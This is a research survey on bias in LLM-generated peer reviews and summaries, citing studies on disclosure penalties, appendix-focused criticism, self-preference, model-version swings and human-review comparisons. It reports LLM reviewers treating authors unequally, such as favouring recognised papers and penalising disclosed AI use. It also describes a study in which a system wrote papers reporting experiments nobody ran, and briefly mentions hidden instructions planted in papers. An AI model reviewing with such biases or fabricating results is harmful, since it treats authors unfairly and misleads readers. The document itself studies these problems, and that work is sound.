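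The table shows the average change in rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the rating given with the statement that the authors used no AI. For the LLMs, the number before the slash is the change when the model gave only a rating, and the number after it is the change when the model wrote a review first. For Jev, the two numbers are the changes in the most likely rating and the expected rating, which correspond to the hard and soft ratings described above.

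| Reviewer | Help with writing | AI agent ran the experiments | AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 / +0.05 | −0.13 / −0.04 | −0.45 / −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 / +0.03 | −0.19 / −0.13 | −0.37 / −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 / +0.13 | −0.14 / −0.03 | −4.12 / −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 / −0.07 | −0.09 / +0.03 | −0.42 / −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 / −0.03 | −0.48 / −0.32 | −0.52 / −0.43 |
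| Jev | −0.01 / +0.01 | −0.11 / −0.44 | −2.42 / −2.68 |

No reviewer significantly penalised AI help with writing, and those that also saw the statements on AI help with code and research did not penalise these either. A large penalty is unlikely, since no 95% confidence interval extends more than 0.21 points below the rating for no AI use.

All six models gave lower ratings when AI had done all the work. The statement about an AI agent lowered ratings significantly for Jev, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash took more than four points off the fully AI-produced papers when it gave only a rating, but about half a point when it wrote a review first.

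Each level of AI use had only one main wording, so it is unclear which part of a statement caused the penalty. The statement that AI did everything was the only one about AI use that didn't mention the authors taking responsibility for the content, and reviewers might have reacted to that omission. The LLMs also ran at low reasoning effort, and none of the six reviewers was an OpenAI model.

It is debatable whether the penalty is a bias, because a reader might reasonably have less confidence in experiments that no person carried out. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, code and data more closely, but these reviewers lowered the rating without checking any code or data. They compare the disclosure to an author's identity, which double-blind review hides to keep it from influencing the judgement. A penalty for disclosure also gives authors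 a reason to understate what the AI did.

How much disclosing AI use harms authors depends on how a conference turns ratings into decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers, and let one accepted paper at a time disclose the use of an AI agent. Reviewing a paper again can change the decision even if the disclosure statement stays the same, so they subtracted the rejections that a repeat review alone would cause. After this correction, disclosure led to the rejection of 13% of the accepted papers when papers were ranked by Jev's most likely rating, and 77% when they were ranked by its expected rating.

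The two figures come from the same reviews. The most likely rating can take at most six values and often stays the same when the probabilities shift slightly. The expected rating took 111 values and fell for almost every paper, and many accepted papers were just above the cut-off. If a conference ranks papers by expected rating, a small difference can therefore decide which ones are accepted, although no current review form works this way.

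The simulation assumes that no other paper reports AI use, but 24 of the 160 real statements that Leysen and colleagues read described work by an AI agent. If every paper disclosed such work and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change.

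## Which biases remain when the authors' names are hidden?

LLM reviews remain biased when the authors' names are hidden. Current models take much of their criticism from a paper's appendix, and they give strong and weak papers nearly the same ratings. Some experiments also find that models prefer LLM-written text. The largest known effect comes from the choice of reviewer model. In two tests, the share of papers rated as acceptable fell from more than 60% to 15% or less when a newer model replaced an older one.

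An LLM can sometimes identify a paper's authors even when their names are hidden. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 papers whose outcomes were already public. The model recognised 28 of them, and it was right all 27 times it named a first author. It recognised only 2 of 30 new submissions to ICLR 2027, so the problem mainly concerns papers with a public history, such as rejected papers that authors resubmit.

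Recognising a paper may also affect a model's verdict on it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reviews that it recognised 11 of the ICLR 2026 papers. It rated all 11 as acceptable, whereas about five would be expected from its ratings of similar papers. The later Opus 5.5 showed no such tendency.

### Criticism from the appendix

Conferences limit the length of a paper's main text but usually not of its appendix, where authors put technical settings and additional experiments. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, measured how much of a review's criticism comes from the appendix. They took 200 papers from each of four conferences (ACL 2026, EMNLP 2026, COLM 2026 and ICLR 2027), all with appendices of at least 15 pages, and made sure none showed its authors' names.

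A model first received the paper and a short request for a review in the style of the conference. The same model then received the paper and its own review, and named up to two sections as the source of each weakness. Separating the steps kept the review request close to what a busy reviewer might type. A weakness counted as appendix-related if any of its support came from the appendix. The four reviewers were two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5).

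For comparison, Ghosh and colleagues took 800 human reviews, one per paper, from ICLR 2021 to 2024, before LLM use could affect the results much. GPT-6.1 Sol named the sections for these reviews.

| | Generated reviews (ICLR 2027) | Human reviews (ICLR 2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses related to the appendix | 62.0% | 8.4% |
| Weaknesses from the appendix alone | 14.2% | 4.4% |

Most of the appendix-related weaknesses in generated reviews therefore involve the main text too. One review, for example, pointed out that an equation in the main text used a different weight from the one in the appendix. If we count only weaknesses that rest entirely on the appendix, the ratio between models and humans falls from about seven to about three.

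Human reviewers and the models also object to different things. Of the human criticisms related to the appendix, 32.2% concerned presentation, often because the authors had moved essential explanations there, compared with 2.1% of the models' criticisms. The models mostly criticised methods, results and analysis, and repeatedly asked for more runs and significance tests. Ghosh and colleagues argue that such points rarely engage with a paper's core idea, but human criticisms of the appendix rarely did so either (1.7%, against 1.4% for the models). Where in a paper the criticisms fall is better evidence of misplaced attention. Human reviewers raised more weaknesses about the first five pages, where authors usually explain their aims and method, while the models almost never criticised the opening pages.

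This focus on the appendix is new, as GPT-5 related fewer than 30% of the weaknesses it listed to the appendix, compared with roughly 60% to 70% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. It also does not depend on the software around the model. On 100 papers, GPT-6 Astra drew more than half of the weaknesses it listed from appendix-related material, whether it was used through the website, a coding agent or direct access to the model.

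Reviews that people submit have started to show the same pattern. The table gives the share of weaknesses that concern the appendix, based on 200 submitted reviews per edition of ICLR.

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 6.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |

The latest reviews came after the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that reviewers copied criticism from such models. By a rough calculation, LLMs would have to supply about 36% of the weaknesses to produce a share of 27.6%, if all other criticism followed the earlier human pattern. But Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the timing is only a correlation.

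The exact percentages should be read with caution. All the papers had long appendices, so the share is probably lower for an ordinary paper. The human and generated reviews also cover different papers and years, and the older papers needed only a ten-page appendix to be included. GPT-6.1 Sol did the labelling, and Ghosh and colleagues checked a sample by hand but report no error rate. Still, the model linked few of the human criticisms to the appendix, so it does not assign every criticism there.

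The study did not test whether the criticisms were correct or whether they lowered scores. In Guo's experiments, the models normally saw only the main text, and when three of them received the full text instead, 67 of 68 ratings stayed the same. The appendix may therefore add objections without changing the rating much, at least on the coarse four-point scale he used.

Authors with long appendices are at the greatest disadvantage, because they have more objections to answer and the area chair sees a longer list of weaknesses. Authors who leave out details give the model less to criticise, even though those details would help others reproduce the work.

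### Do LLM-assisted reviews favour LLM-assisted papers?

If LLMs give higher ratings to text in their own style, papers written with their help should score better when the reviewer also uses one. Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. Papers with little or no LLM text received an average rating of 5.12 from human-written reviews and 5.37 from LLM-assisted ones, a gap of 0.25 points. For LLM-assisted papers, the averages were 4.15 and 4.78, a gap of 0.63.

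Sharma and colleagues first tested whether differences between research areas explained this, using the regression

rating = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃(P × R) + research area + error

Here P is 1 for an LLM-assisted paper and R is 1 for an LLM-assisted review; each is 0 otherwise. The coefficient β₃ measures the extra generosity of LLM-assisted reviews towards LLM-assisted papers.

| Quantity | Meaning | Estimate (95% interval) |
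|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Baseline rating, no LLM assistance on either side | 5.15 (5.03 to 5.26) |
| β₂ | Effect of an LLM-assisted review on other papers | +0.25 (0.22 to 0.28) |
| β₂ + β₃ | Effect of an LLM-assisted review on LLM-assisted papers | +0.63 (0.48 to 0.78) |
| β₃ | Difference between the two effects | +0.38 (0.22 to 0.53) |

Research area therefore explains almost none of the gap. But the regression still compares different papers, which may differ in quality. Sharma and colleagues next compared ratings within each of 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. Ratings in LLM-assisted reviews were 0.34 points higher for LLM-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for the others. The difference between these two figures shrank to 0.10 points and was no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.058).

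General leniency towards weak papers can explain what remains. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as an indicator of its quality. When that review gave a rating of 3 or less, ratings in LLM-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in the other human reviews. For better papers, the gap nearly disappeared. By their counts, 52% of LLM-assisted papers were in this weakest group, compared with 28% of other papers. If LLM-assisted reviews rated every weak paper 0.45 points higher, whether or not an LLM helped write it, that alone would produce a difference of about 0.11 points in favour of LLM-assisted papers.

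This does not rule out a small preference. One review is a noisy measure of quality, and the four quality groups contained only 29 to 173 LLM-assisted papers each. Within these groups, the same-paper comparison found no significant difference, but the regression still found a significant difference of about 0.5 points for papers of middling quality. Among accepted papers, β₃ was 0.13 and not significant, though acceptance depends on the ratings. The harm is clearer for better papers, which compete for places with weak papers that receive inflated ratings.

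### Nearly the same rating for every paper

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews without a human reviewer. It gave almost every ICLR 2025 paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. It rated LLM-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and other papers 1.62 points higher.

A reviewer with no preference could produce this apparent favouritism towards LLM-assisted papers. In the 2024 and 2025 data, LLM-assisted papers scored about one point lower than other papers in human-written reviews. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would therefore appear about one point more generous to the LLM-assisted ones. Among accepted papers, GPT-4o was no more generous to LLM-assisted papers than to others.

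Newer models still give scores in a narrow range. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three LLMs with human reviewers on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. The human ratings distinguished papers chosen for a talk from those chosen for a poster, but none of the models' ratings did. Guo had twenty models released in 2026 score papers from 1 to 4, and they gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, compared with 60 of 72 reviews by humans.

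Compression harms researchers who write outstanding papers because the rating no longer sets their work apart. GPT-6 Astra gave a 1 or a 2 to 18 of 20 award-winning papers that it did not recognise. However, the models can distinguish between papers better than these ratings suggest. When Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate the percentile of each of 99 papers among all submissions, its answers correlated at 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers. The correlation for a third human reviewer was 0.23, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true difference could be close to zero.

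### Preference for LLM-written text

Controlled experiments give stronger evidence of a preference for LLM-written text, at least for product descriptions. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) paired human-written descriptions of 109 products with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 descriptions of the same products. They asked eight LLMs which product to choose, without saying who had written the text. Each pair appeared in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first.

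The models chose the product with GPT-4's description in 53% to 96% of valid comparisons, depending on the model and the prompt. Human research assistants preferred GPT-4's descriptions in 28% of cases. Sellers who write their own descriptions would be at a disadvantage if customers let an LLM choose for them.

Laurito and colleagues call their result for research papers inconclusive. The models chose GPT-4's version of an abstract in 52% to 82% of comparisons, but the human assistants also preferred it in 60%, so GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts. The published version, *AI–AI bias* (2025), reports that LLMs on average chose LLM-presented items more often than humans did.

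LLM evaluators may prefer LLM-written text in general rather than their own text in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable additional preference for a model's own text in data on this bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of self-preference and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the evaluator's uncertainty. Familiarity is one possible reason for a shared preference. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites earlier findings that LLM evaluators rate text higher when they find it more predictable.

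*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written ICLR submissions with 100 full papers that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated the LLM-written papers higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points on a ten-point scale.

The LLM-written papers reported experiments that nobody had run. The writing system predicted the results, and Li, Gu and colleagues capped each predicted improvement at the improvement reported in the matching human paper. For the 15 pairs in which the LLM reviewers most favoured the LLM-written paper, human judges chose the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the LLM paper in 33.3%. These pairs were the most extreme cases, so they are weak evidence of how often humans and models disagree overall. The human and LLM papers also differed in ideas and results, not just in style.

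These findings are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues. A choice between two descriptions of the same thing can reveal a slight preference that differences in content would hide in ordinary reviews. The conference reviews also involved humans, who could ignore or change what the LLM wrote.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Style over Substance?* that rewording a paper without adding content can raise its score from an LLM reviewer. This puts authors who write only for human readers at a disadvantage.

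The same study is more reassuring for people who write in a second language. An LLM rewrote 504 papers in two styles, one typical of native English writers and one of non-native writers, and none of six LLM reviewers significantly favoured either style. When the prompt told three of them to give weight to style, they clearly preferred the native one, so those three could detect the difference. Both versions were grammatical, so the experiment does not show how the models treat papers with language errors.

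### Limitations that authors admit

Authors are supposed to state the limitations of their work, and LLM reviewers often repeat them. According to *Are We There Yet?* (2024), generated reviews matched the limitations that authors disclosed 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did. If the leak-detection paper listed testing in only four cities as a limitation, a generated review might list the same thing as a weakness. The review would be accurate, but it would tell the area chair nothing that the paper had not already disclosed.

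This could penalise authors for being candid. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) notes that authors already understate limitations because they fear rejection. If the reviewer mostly repeats what authors admit, those who hide a problem may receive a shorter list of weaknesses than those who disclose it.

Recent models, however, do not clearly score papers lower for admitting limitations. Guo deleted statements of limitations and negative results from 21 papers, and compared the effect with deleting the same amount of background text. Without the admissions, the papers' estimated percentiles fell by 1.1 points for two GPT models and by 1.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Neither change was clearly different from zero. Claude models from Opus 5 onwards also praised honest reporting of limitations in 50% to 67% of their reviews, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6. Candid authors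 may still be at a disadvantage if a reviewer repeats a limitation they admitted and the area chair thinks the reviewer found it independently.

LLM reviewers may also be biased against papers about the failures of AI systems. Li, Gu and colleagues found that their three LLM reviewers rated papers about risks, bias or model failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers that proposed new methods and had the same human review score. The researchers first noticed this pattern among papers that kept receiving low scores in their simulation, so a test on new papers would provide stronger evidence.

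### Different verdicts from different versions

The model version a reviewer uses can matter more than any feature of the paper discussed so far, and authors usually cannot know which model that will be. In November 2026, before the conference made its decisions, Guo had models review submissions to ICLR 2027. He counted a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 as a vote to accept.

| Models compared | Papers | Earlier model: votes to accept | Later model: votes to accept |
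|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% |

No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. Random variation cannot explain this shift, since rerunning the same model on a smaller set of 24 papers changed at most five verdicts. But only six of the eleven updates between consecutive model generations had a large effect, lowering the share of votes to accept by 25 to 71 percentage points. The other five changed it by at most 12 points.

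When the models were told that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 still voted to accept 92% of the papers in the smaller set, and Opus 5.5 voted to accept 12%.

To find the cause, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the reviews and had each version rate the other's criticism as well as its own. Replacing the earlier version's criticism with the later version's lowered the share of votes to accept by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. After a neutral rewrite, the Opus 5.5 reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses on 30 papers and judged that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6.

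The two Opus versions agreed much more on which papers were stronger than on how many to accept. Their percentile estimates for 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, but their shares of votes to accept differed by 44 percentage points. The harm therefore falls mainly on authors whose papers happen to go to a stricter version, especially if a conference compares its ratings directly with those from a more lenient one.

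## Are generated reviews less fair than human ones?

It is not clear whether generated reviews are less fair than human ones. Human reviewers also favour famous authors, and they often disagree about which papers to accept. In several recent comparisons, judges found generated reviews more useful than human ones, but the comparisons did not test whether the reviews treated authors equally. The clearest difference is that a single model can apply the same bias to every paper at a conference, whereas the biases of many human reviewers partly cancel out.

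### Bias and chance in human review

In 2016, Kanu Okike and colleagues gave the same invented manuscript to 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal. Half saw no authors' names. The others read that the authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, from prestigious institutions. *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* (Henry, 2016) reports that reviewers who saw the famous names were more likely to recommend publication. This was a counterfactual audit of human reviewers, but an extreme one, since few authors are so eminent.

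Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran an experiment on real submissions to WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Each paper had four reviewers, only two of whom saw the authors' names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by about 1.6 for papers from famous authors or top universities, and by 2.1 for papers from top companies. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 would raise a 50% chance of a favourable recommendation to about 62%.

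These effects look larger than most of those in the LLM audits, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different papers, scales and degrees of fame. *Evaluating the potential risks of employing large language models in peer review* cites a finding that LLMs might even reduce the preference for authors at prestigious institutions.

Human review also depends heavily on chance. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), 49.5% of the papers that one committee accepted in 2014 were rejected by the other, as were 50.6% in 2021. A committee that accepted a quarter of all papers at random would reject three quarters of the other committee's choices. The real committees agreed more often than that, but a paper accepted by one could easily have been rejected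 by the other.

Human reviewers of the same paper also tend to notice different things. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the points two human reviewers raised overlapped by only 29% on average for papers in Nature journals and 35% for ICLR papers. Such disagreement is unfair to individual authors, but it is not necessarily a bias against any group.

### A comparison with well-paid experts

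The strongest case for generated reviews comes from King and Worthington, two Harvard researchers who published a comparison of generated and human reviews in October 2026. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. The experts don't see the authors' names, and the service asks them to read the entire paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

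*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with rapidPeer's instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. The judge, GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, first decided which of seven areas applied to the paper (theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources). It then ranked the human and the generated review overall and in each relevant area, and scored both from 0 to 10. Every comparison ran with the reviews in both orders, and a review won only if the judge ranked it higher both times.

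*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the generated review to the human one in every pair. When GPT-5.5 also received the manuscript, it still preferred the generated review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. Three former journal editors, who did not know that an LLM had written one review in each pair, chose the generated one in 26 of 30 judgements. The generated reviews made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

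An LLM judge may prefer LLM-written text. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the style of the generated ones, and the generated reviews kept their advantage. They also kept it when only reviews of similar length were compared. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) used a different measure and found that generated reviews covered more of the concerns human reviewers had raised than an individual reviewer did, but this advantage largely disappeared after controlling for length.

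Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects objections from other researchers. Most of the papers were quantitative, and the editors may not have been experts on the papers they judged. An LLM also produced the criteria for comparing reviews. King and Worthington had experts check these criteria, but did not compare them with criteria written by people. The editors' 30 judgements also cover only ten pairs of reviews, which weakens their result. These objections cast more doubt on the size of the advantage than on its direction, and Erz himself considers LLMs excellent at reviewing papers.

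In one proposal that King and Worthington discuss, a journal publishes an official review prompt, and authors submit the generated review with their paper and a letter explaining where they disagree with it. Turner adds that the editor could compare this review with a second one generated from a private prompt, ask human reviewers about hard cases, and make the final decision.

The experiment supports the part of this proposal about advising authors. It does not show that a model can decide which papers deserve publication, since rapidPeer's reviewers are instructed not to focus on that. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if all of science relied on them. Dolan reports the worry that scientific thinking could become more uniform.

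### Two journals and a conference

Two other comparisons from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about ordinary journal reviews. In one, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok studied 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They concluded that AI can help screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement.

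*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared human and generated reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half accepted and half rejected. It used 77 human reviews and 41 generated with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in "deep research" mode, in which the model works for several minutes. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in one format to hide their origin, and two editors then scored them from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. The generated reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14, compared with 11.4 for the human ones, and scored significantly higher on every quality except politeness. The paper's summary lists only five of these six differences.

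However, the generated reviews' recommendations were no better than those of human reviewers. The generated reviews matched the journal's final decision for 27 of 40 papers (68%), and the majority of human reviewers matched it for 23 of the 32 papers with a clear majority (72%). The sample is too small to establish Zancanaro and colleagues' claim that the generated reviews are non-inferior. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points worse than the human majority to 17 points better.

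The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things and used the models in different ways. One looked at the substance and variety of the comments, while the other had editors score qualities such as focus, precision and clarity of the recommendation.

The AAAI-26 deployment used GPT-5 to add a generated review to the human ones for 22,977 papers. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and area chairs, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2.

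The respondents gave the generated reviews higher ratings for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points they had not considered (0.61) and thoroughness (0.48). But they also agreed more strongly that these reviews overemphasised minor issues (0.38) and contained technical errors (0.22). Overall, 53.9% found the generated reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

Among reviewers and area chairs, 46.6% thought the generated review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% thought it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments, the most frequent complaint about the system was its poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

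The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews came from an LLM. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about generated ones, so some of the differences in the overall averages may reflect who answered. The preference for generated reviews was stronger among authors than among reviewers and area chairs.

Biswas and colleagues also tested accuracy more directly by having an LLM plant 783 errors, one at a time, in copies of 120 published papers. The full AAAI system detected 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The staged design did not help at every step. The stage that assessed significance found 53% of the errors in that category, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

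### Useful, accurate and fair are different things

These studies mostly measure whether a review is useful or accurate. A useful review helps authors improve a paper or editors judge it, and an accurate one makes correct statements about the paper. A review treats authors alike if it would give the same paper the same evaluation whoever had written it.

A review can be useful and accurate but still fail this last test. Suppose an LLM-generated review correctly points out that the leak-detection paper uses some of the same recordings for training and testing. The review recommends a corrected experiment if the author works at a famous university, but gives the overlap as a reason to reject the paper if the author works at an unknown one. Either version identifies a real problem and helps the author fix it, so a judge who sees only one cannot detect the unequal treatment.

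A large gain in average accuracy can still leave some authors worse off. Suppose 12% of the claims in human reviews are wrong in every field, and an LLM lowers the overall rate to 4%. If all the remaining errors are in one field that receives a fifth of the claims, the error rate in that field rises to 20%, and its researchers face more false criticism than they did from human reviewers.

Equal treatment does not guarantee a useful review either, because a reviewer that accepts every paper gives all authors the same verdict but does not help an editor choose between them. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), six OpenAI models reviewed 137 anonymised papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four accepted nearly every paper, although the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter.

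None of the studies that favoured generated reviews tested whether the reviews treated authors equally. King and Worthington removed the authors' names from the manuscripts and did not compare versions of a manuscript under different names. The cardiology study scored "balance", but this meant fairness to a paper's strengths and weaknesses. AAAI-26 used double-blind review, and its survey did not ask about equal treatment of authors. Some respondents praised the generated reviews as more objective, but they could not see how the same paper would have fared under another name.

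Hiding authors' names prevents a model from reacting to them directly, unless it recognises the paper. The favourable results are therefore most relevant to double-blind review. They provide little evidence about journals that show reviewers the names, and they do not rule out bias related to a paper's topic, style or length.

### One bias across thousands of papers

When several people review a paper, some of their biases cancel out. Arbuzov's model makes this precise by splitting a reviewer's error into a bias that all reviewers share, a bias that varies between them, and random noise that changes with each judgement. If k reviewers average their scores, the variance of the varying bias becomes

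σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ) / k]

where σ² is its variance for one reviewer and ρ is the correlation between the biases of any two reviewers on the panel. If the biases are unrelated (ρ = 0), four reviewers reduce the variance to a quarter. If they are identical (ρ = 1), adding reviewers does not reduce it at all. In Arbuzov's example, twelve reviewers with a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random noise still averages out, so the panel's scores look more reliable than they are.

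Averaging several runs of the same model does not remove its bias, because every run has the same bias. Suppose human reviewers disagree about papers that adapt a method from another field, as the leak-detection paper does. Some add 0.8 points and others subtract 0.8, and the average preference is zero. In a panel of four, these preferences will often nearly cancel, and although some authors are unlucky, such papers do not score lower as a group. If one model that subtracts 0.8 points reviews them all, every such paper loses 0.8 points, however often the conference repeats the review. An author who resubmits elsewhere may also get the same model again, whereas a new human panel would have different preferences.

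Diversity among human reviewers does not help against a bias that most of them share. The experiments with famous authors suggest that most reviewers share a preference for prestige. A model with a weaker preference could be fairer than a human committee, even though its bias applies to every paper.

Data from ICLR 2026 are consistent with human reviews providing more independent judgements. Baumann and colleagues examined 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one that a detector had classified as AI-generated. They measured how well the average score separated accepted papers from rejected ones using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.82 for human scores and 0.71 for AI scores. On papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed to 0.80 versus 0.75.

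Baumann and colleagues link this gap to the similarity between AI reviews, but there are other possible explanations. The area chairs read the human reviews before deciding, and they may have given less weight to reviews they suspected were AI-generated. Human and AI scores together predicted the decisions best, with an AUC of 0.88. This may be because the AI reviews added some information, though having more scores would also improve the prediction.

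The harm from a model's bias depends on the model's role in the review process. At AAAI-26, the generated review gave no score and appeared beside at least two human reviews, so people could ignore it. If a conference used one model's ratings to reject papers without human review, nothing would offset the bias.

### Is one model easier to correct?

Supporters of generated reviews can reply that a bias in one model is easier to find and fix than the biases of thousands of people. Okike and colleagues needed 119 reviewers to test one manuscript, while Howell and colleagues could collect hundreds of thousands of responses from one LLM. If an audit finds a problem, changing the model or its prompt affects every later review, whereas a conference cannot quickly retrain thousands of committee members. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026) argue for AI review that is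 transparent, open to challenge and specific to each journal.

This is an advantage only if somebody carries out the right audit. For AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues saved the output of every stage so that people could inspect it. They also had a second LLM check the reviews for offensive language and for judgements that might reflect bias over gender, geography or other factors, and they read the reviews it flagged. But the second LLM saw only the review, not the paper, so it could catch an openly prejudiced remark but could not detect that a criticized paper would have been praised under another author's name.

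Transparency can also conflict with security. Biswas and colleagues did not publish their exact prompts, because authors could use them to tailor papers to the system or to hide instructions in the text. Withholding them makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the reviews and check them for bias.

An audit can also go out of date quickly. In Guo's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 was far stricter than Opus 4.6 on the same papers. A conference that has tested one version for bias would need to test the next one before relying on it.

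## Why can a summary supported by its sources still be unfair?

A summary can have a source for every statement and still be unfair. Grounding limits what a summary may contain, but fairness also depends on what it leaves out, how much weight it gives each point, and whether the sources were fair. A summary that omits a serious defect can still get perfect scores on the usual quality measures. Two fairness standards, proportional representation and equal coverage, would reveal such an omission. But they can give conflicting results, and neither measures whether a criticism is correct, which matters especially for research papers.

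### How an accurate summary becomes unfair

A summary can accurately repeat a prejudiced remark. The third reviewer in the leak-detection example told the authors to find a native speaker, which is a guess about where they come from. A meta-review with the sentence "One reviewer recommends help from a native speaker" reports this correctly, but it also repeats the guess to everyone who reads it. Keeping only the comment that Section 3 is hard to follow would be fairer to the authors, but the text would be no better supported by the reviews.

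A summary can also leave out what one group says. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, used 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, 62% of them by women. Initial analyses had found that women mentioned serious side effects, such as heart palpitations and shortness of breath, while men did not. A summary that drew only on the men's tweets would be accurate, but its readers would not learn about these side effects. Dash and colleagues found that algorithms of the time, which built summaries by selecting tweets, often gave a group a much larger or smaller share of the summary than it had of the source, even though the groups' tweets were of comparable quality.

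Finally, a summary can give accurate points the wrong weight or tone. Suppose 40 guests praise a hotel's staff and one complains about them. Their comments support the sentence "Opinions of the staff are mixed", but that sentence makes the complaint look about as common as the praise.

LLM summaries change the tone of their sources fairly often, at least with older and smaller models. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four LLMs summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o Mini then classified each review and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 14.5% to 16% of cases for three of the models and in 34.5% for the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. It most often changed from positive to neutral, which puts sellers of well-liked products at a disadvantage. Some of these changes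 may be classification errors.

### What the usual measures miss

Suppose a running shoe has ten reviews. Eight contain only praise. All eight call the shoe comfortable, three call it light, two say that it fits true to size, and three report little wear after months of running. The other two reviewers write only that the sole split within a month. An LLM produces this summary:

> The shoe is comfortable. It is light. It fits true to size. Some buyers report little wear after months of running.

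A support score is the share of a summary's statements that have a source. Here all four do, so the score is 100%. Aspect coverage is also perfect, because the reviews and the summary both discuss comfort, weight, fit and durability. Durability counts as covered because the summary mentions the three buyers who were happy with it, even though it omits the two whose soles split.

Real summaries have similar gaps. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a summary that GPT-3.5 wrote from four reviews of a chair, two positive and two negative. The summary recommends the chair for people starting a home shop and mentions complaints about a strong smell and doubts about the quality. It omits one buyer's report that the footrest was unstable and that the chair was neon orange instead of red.

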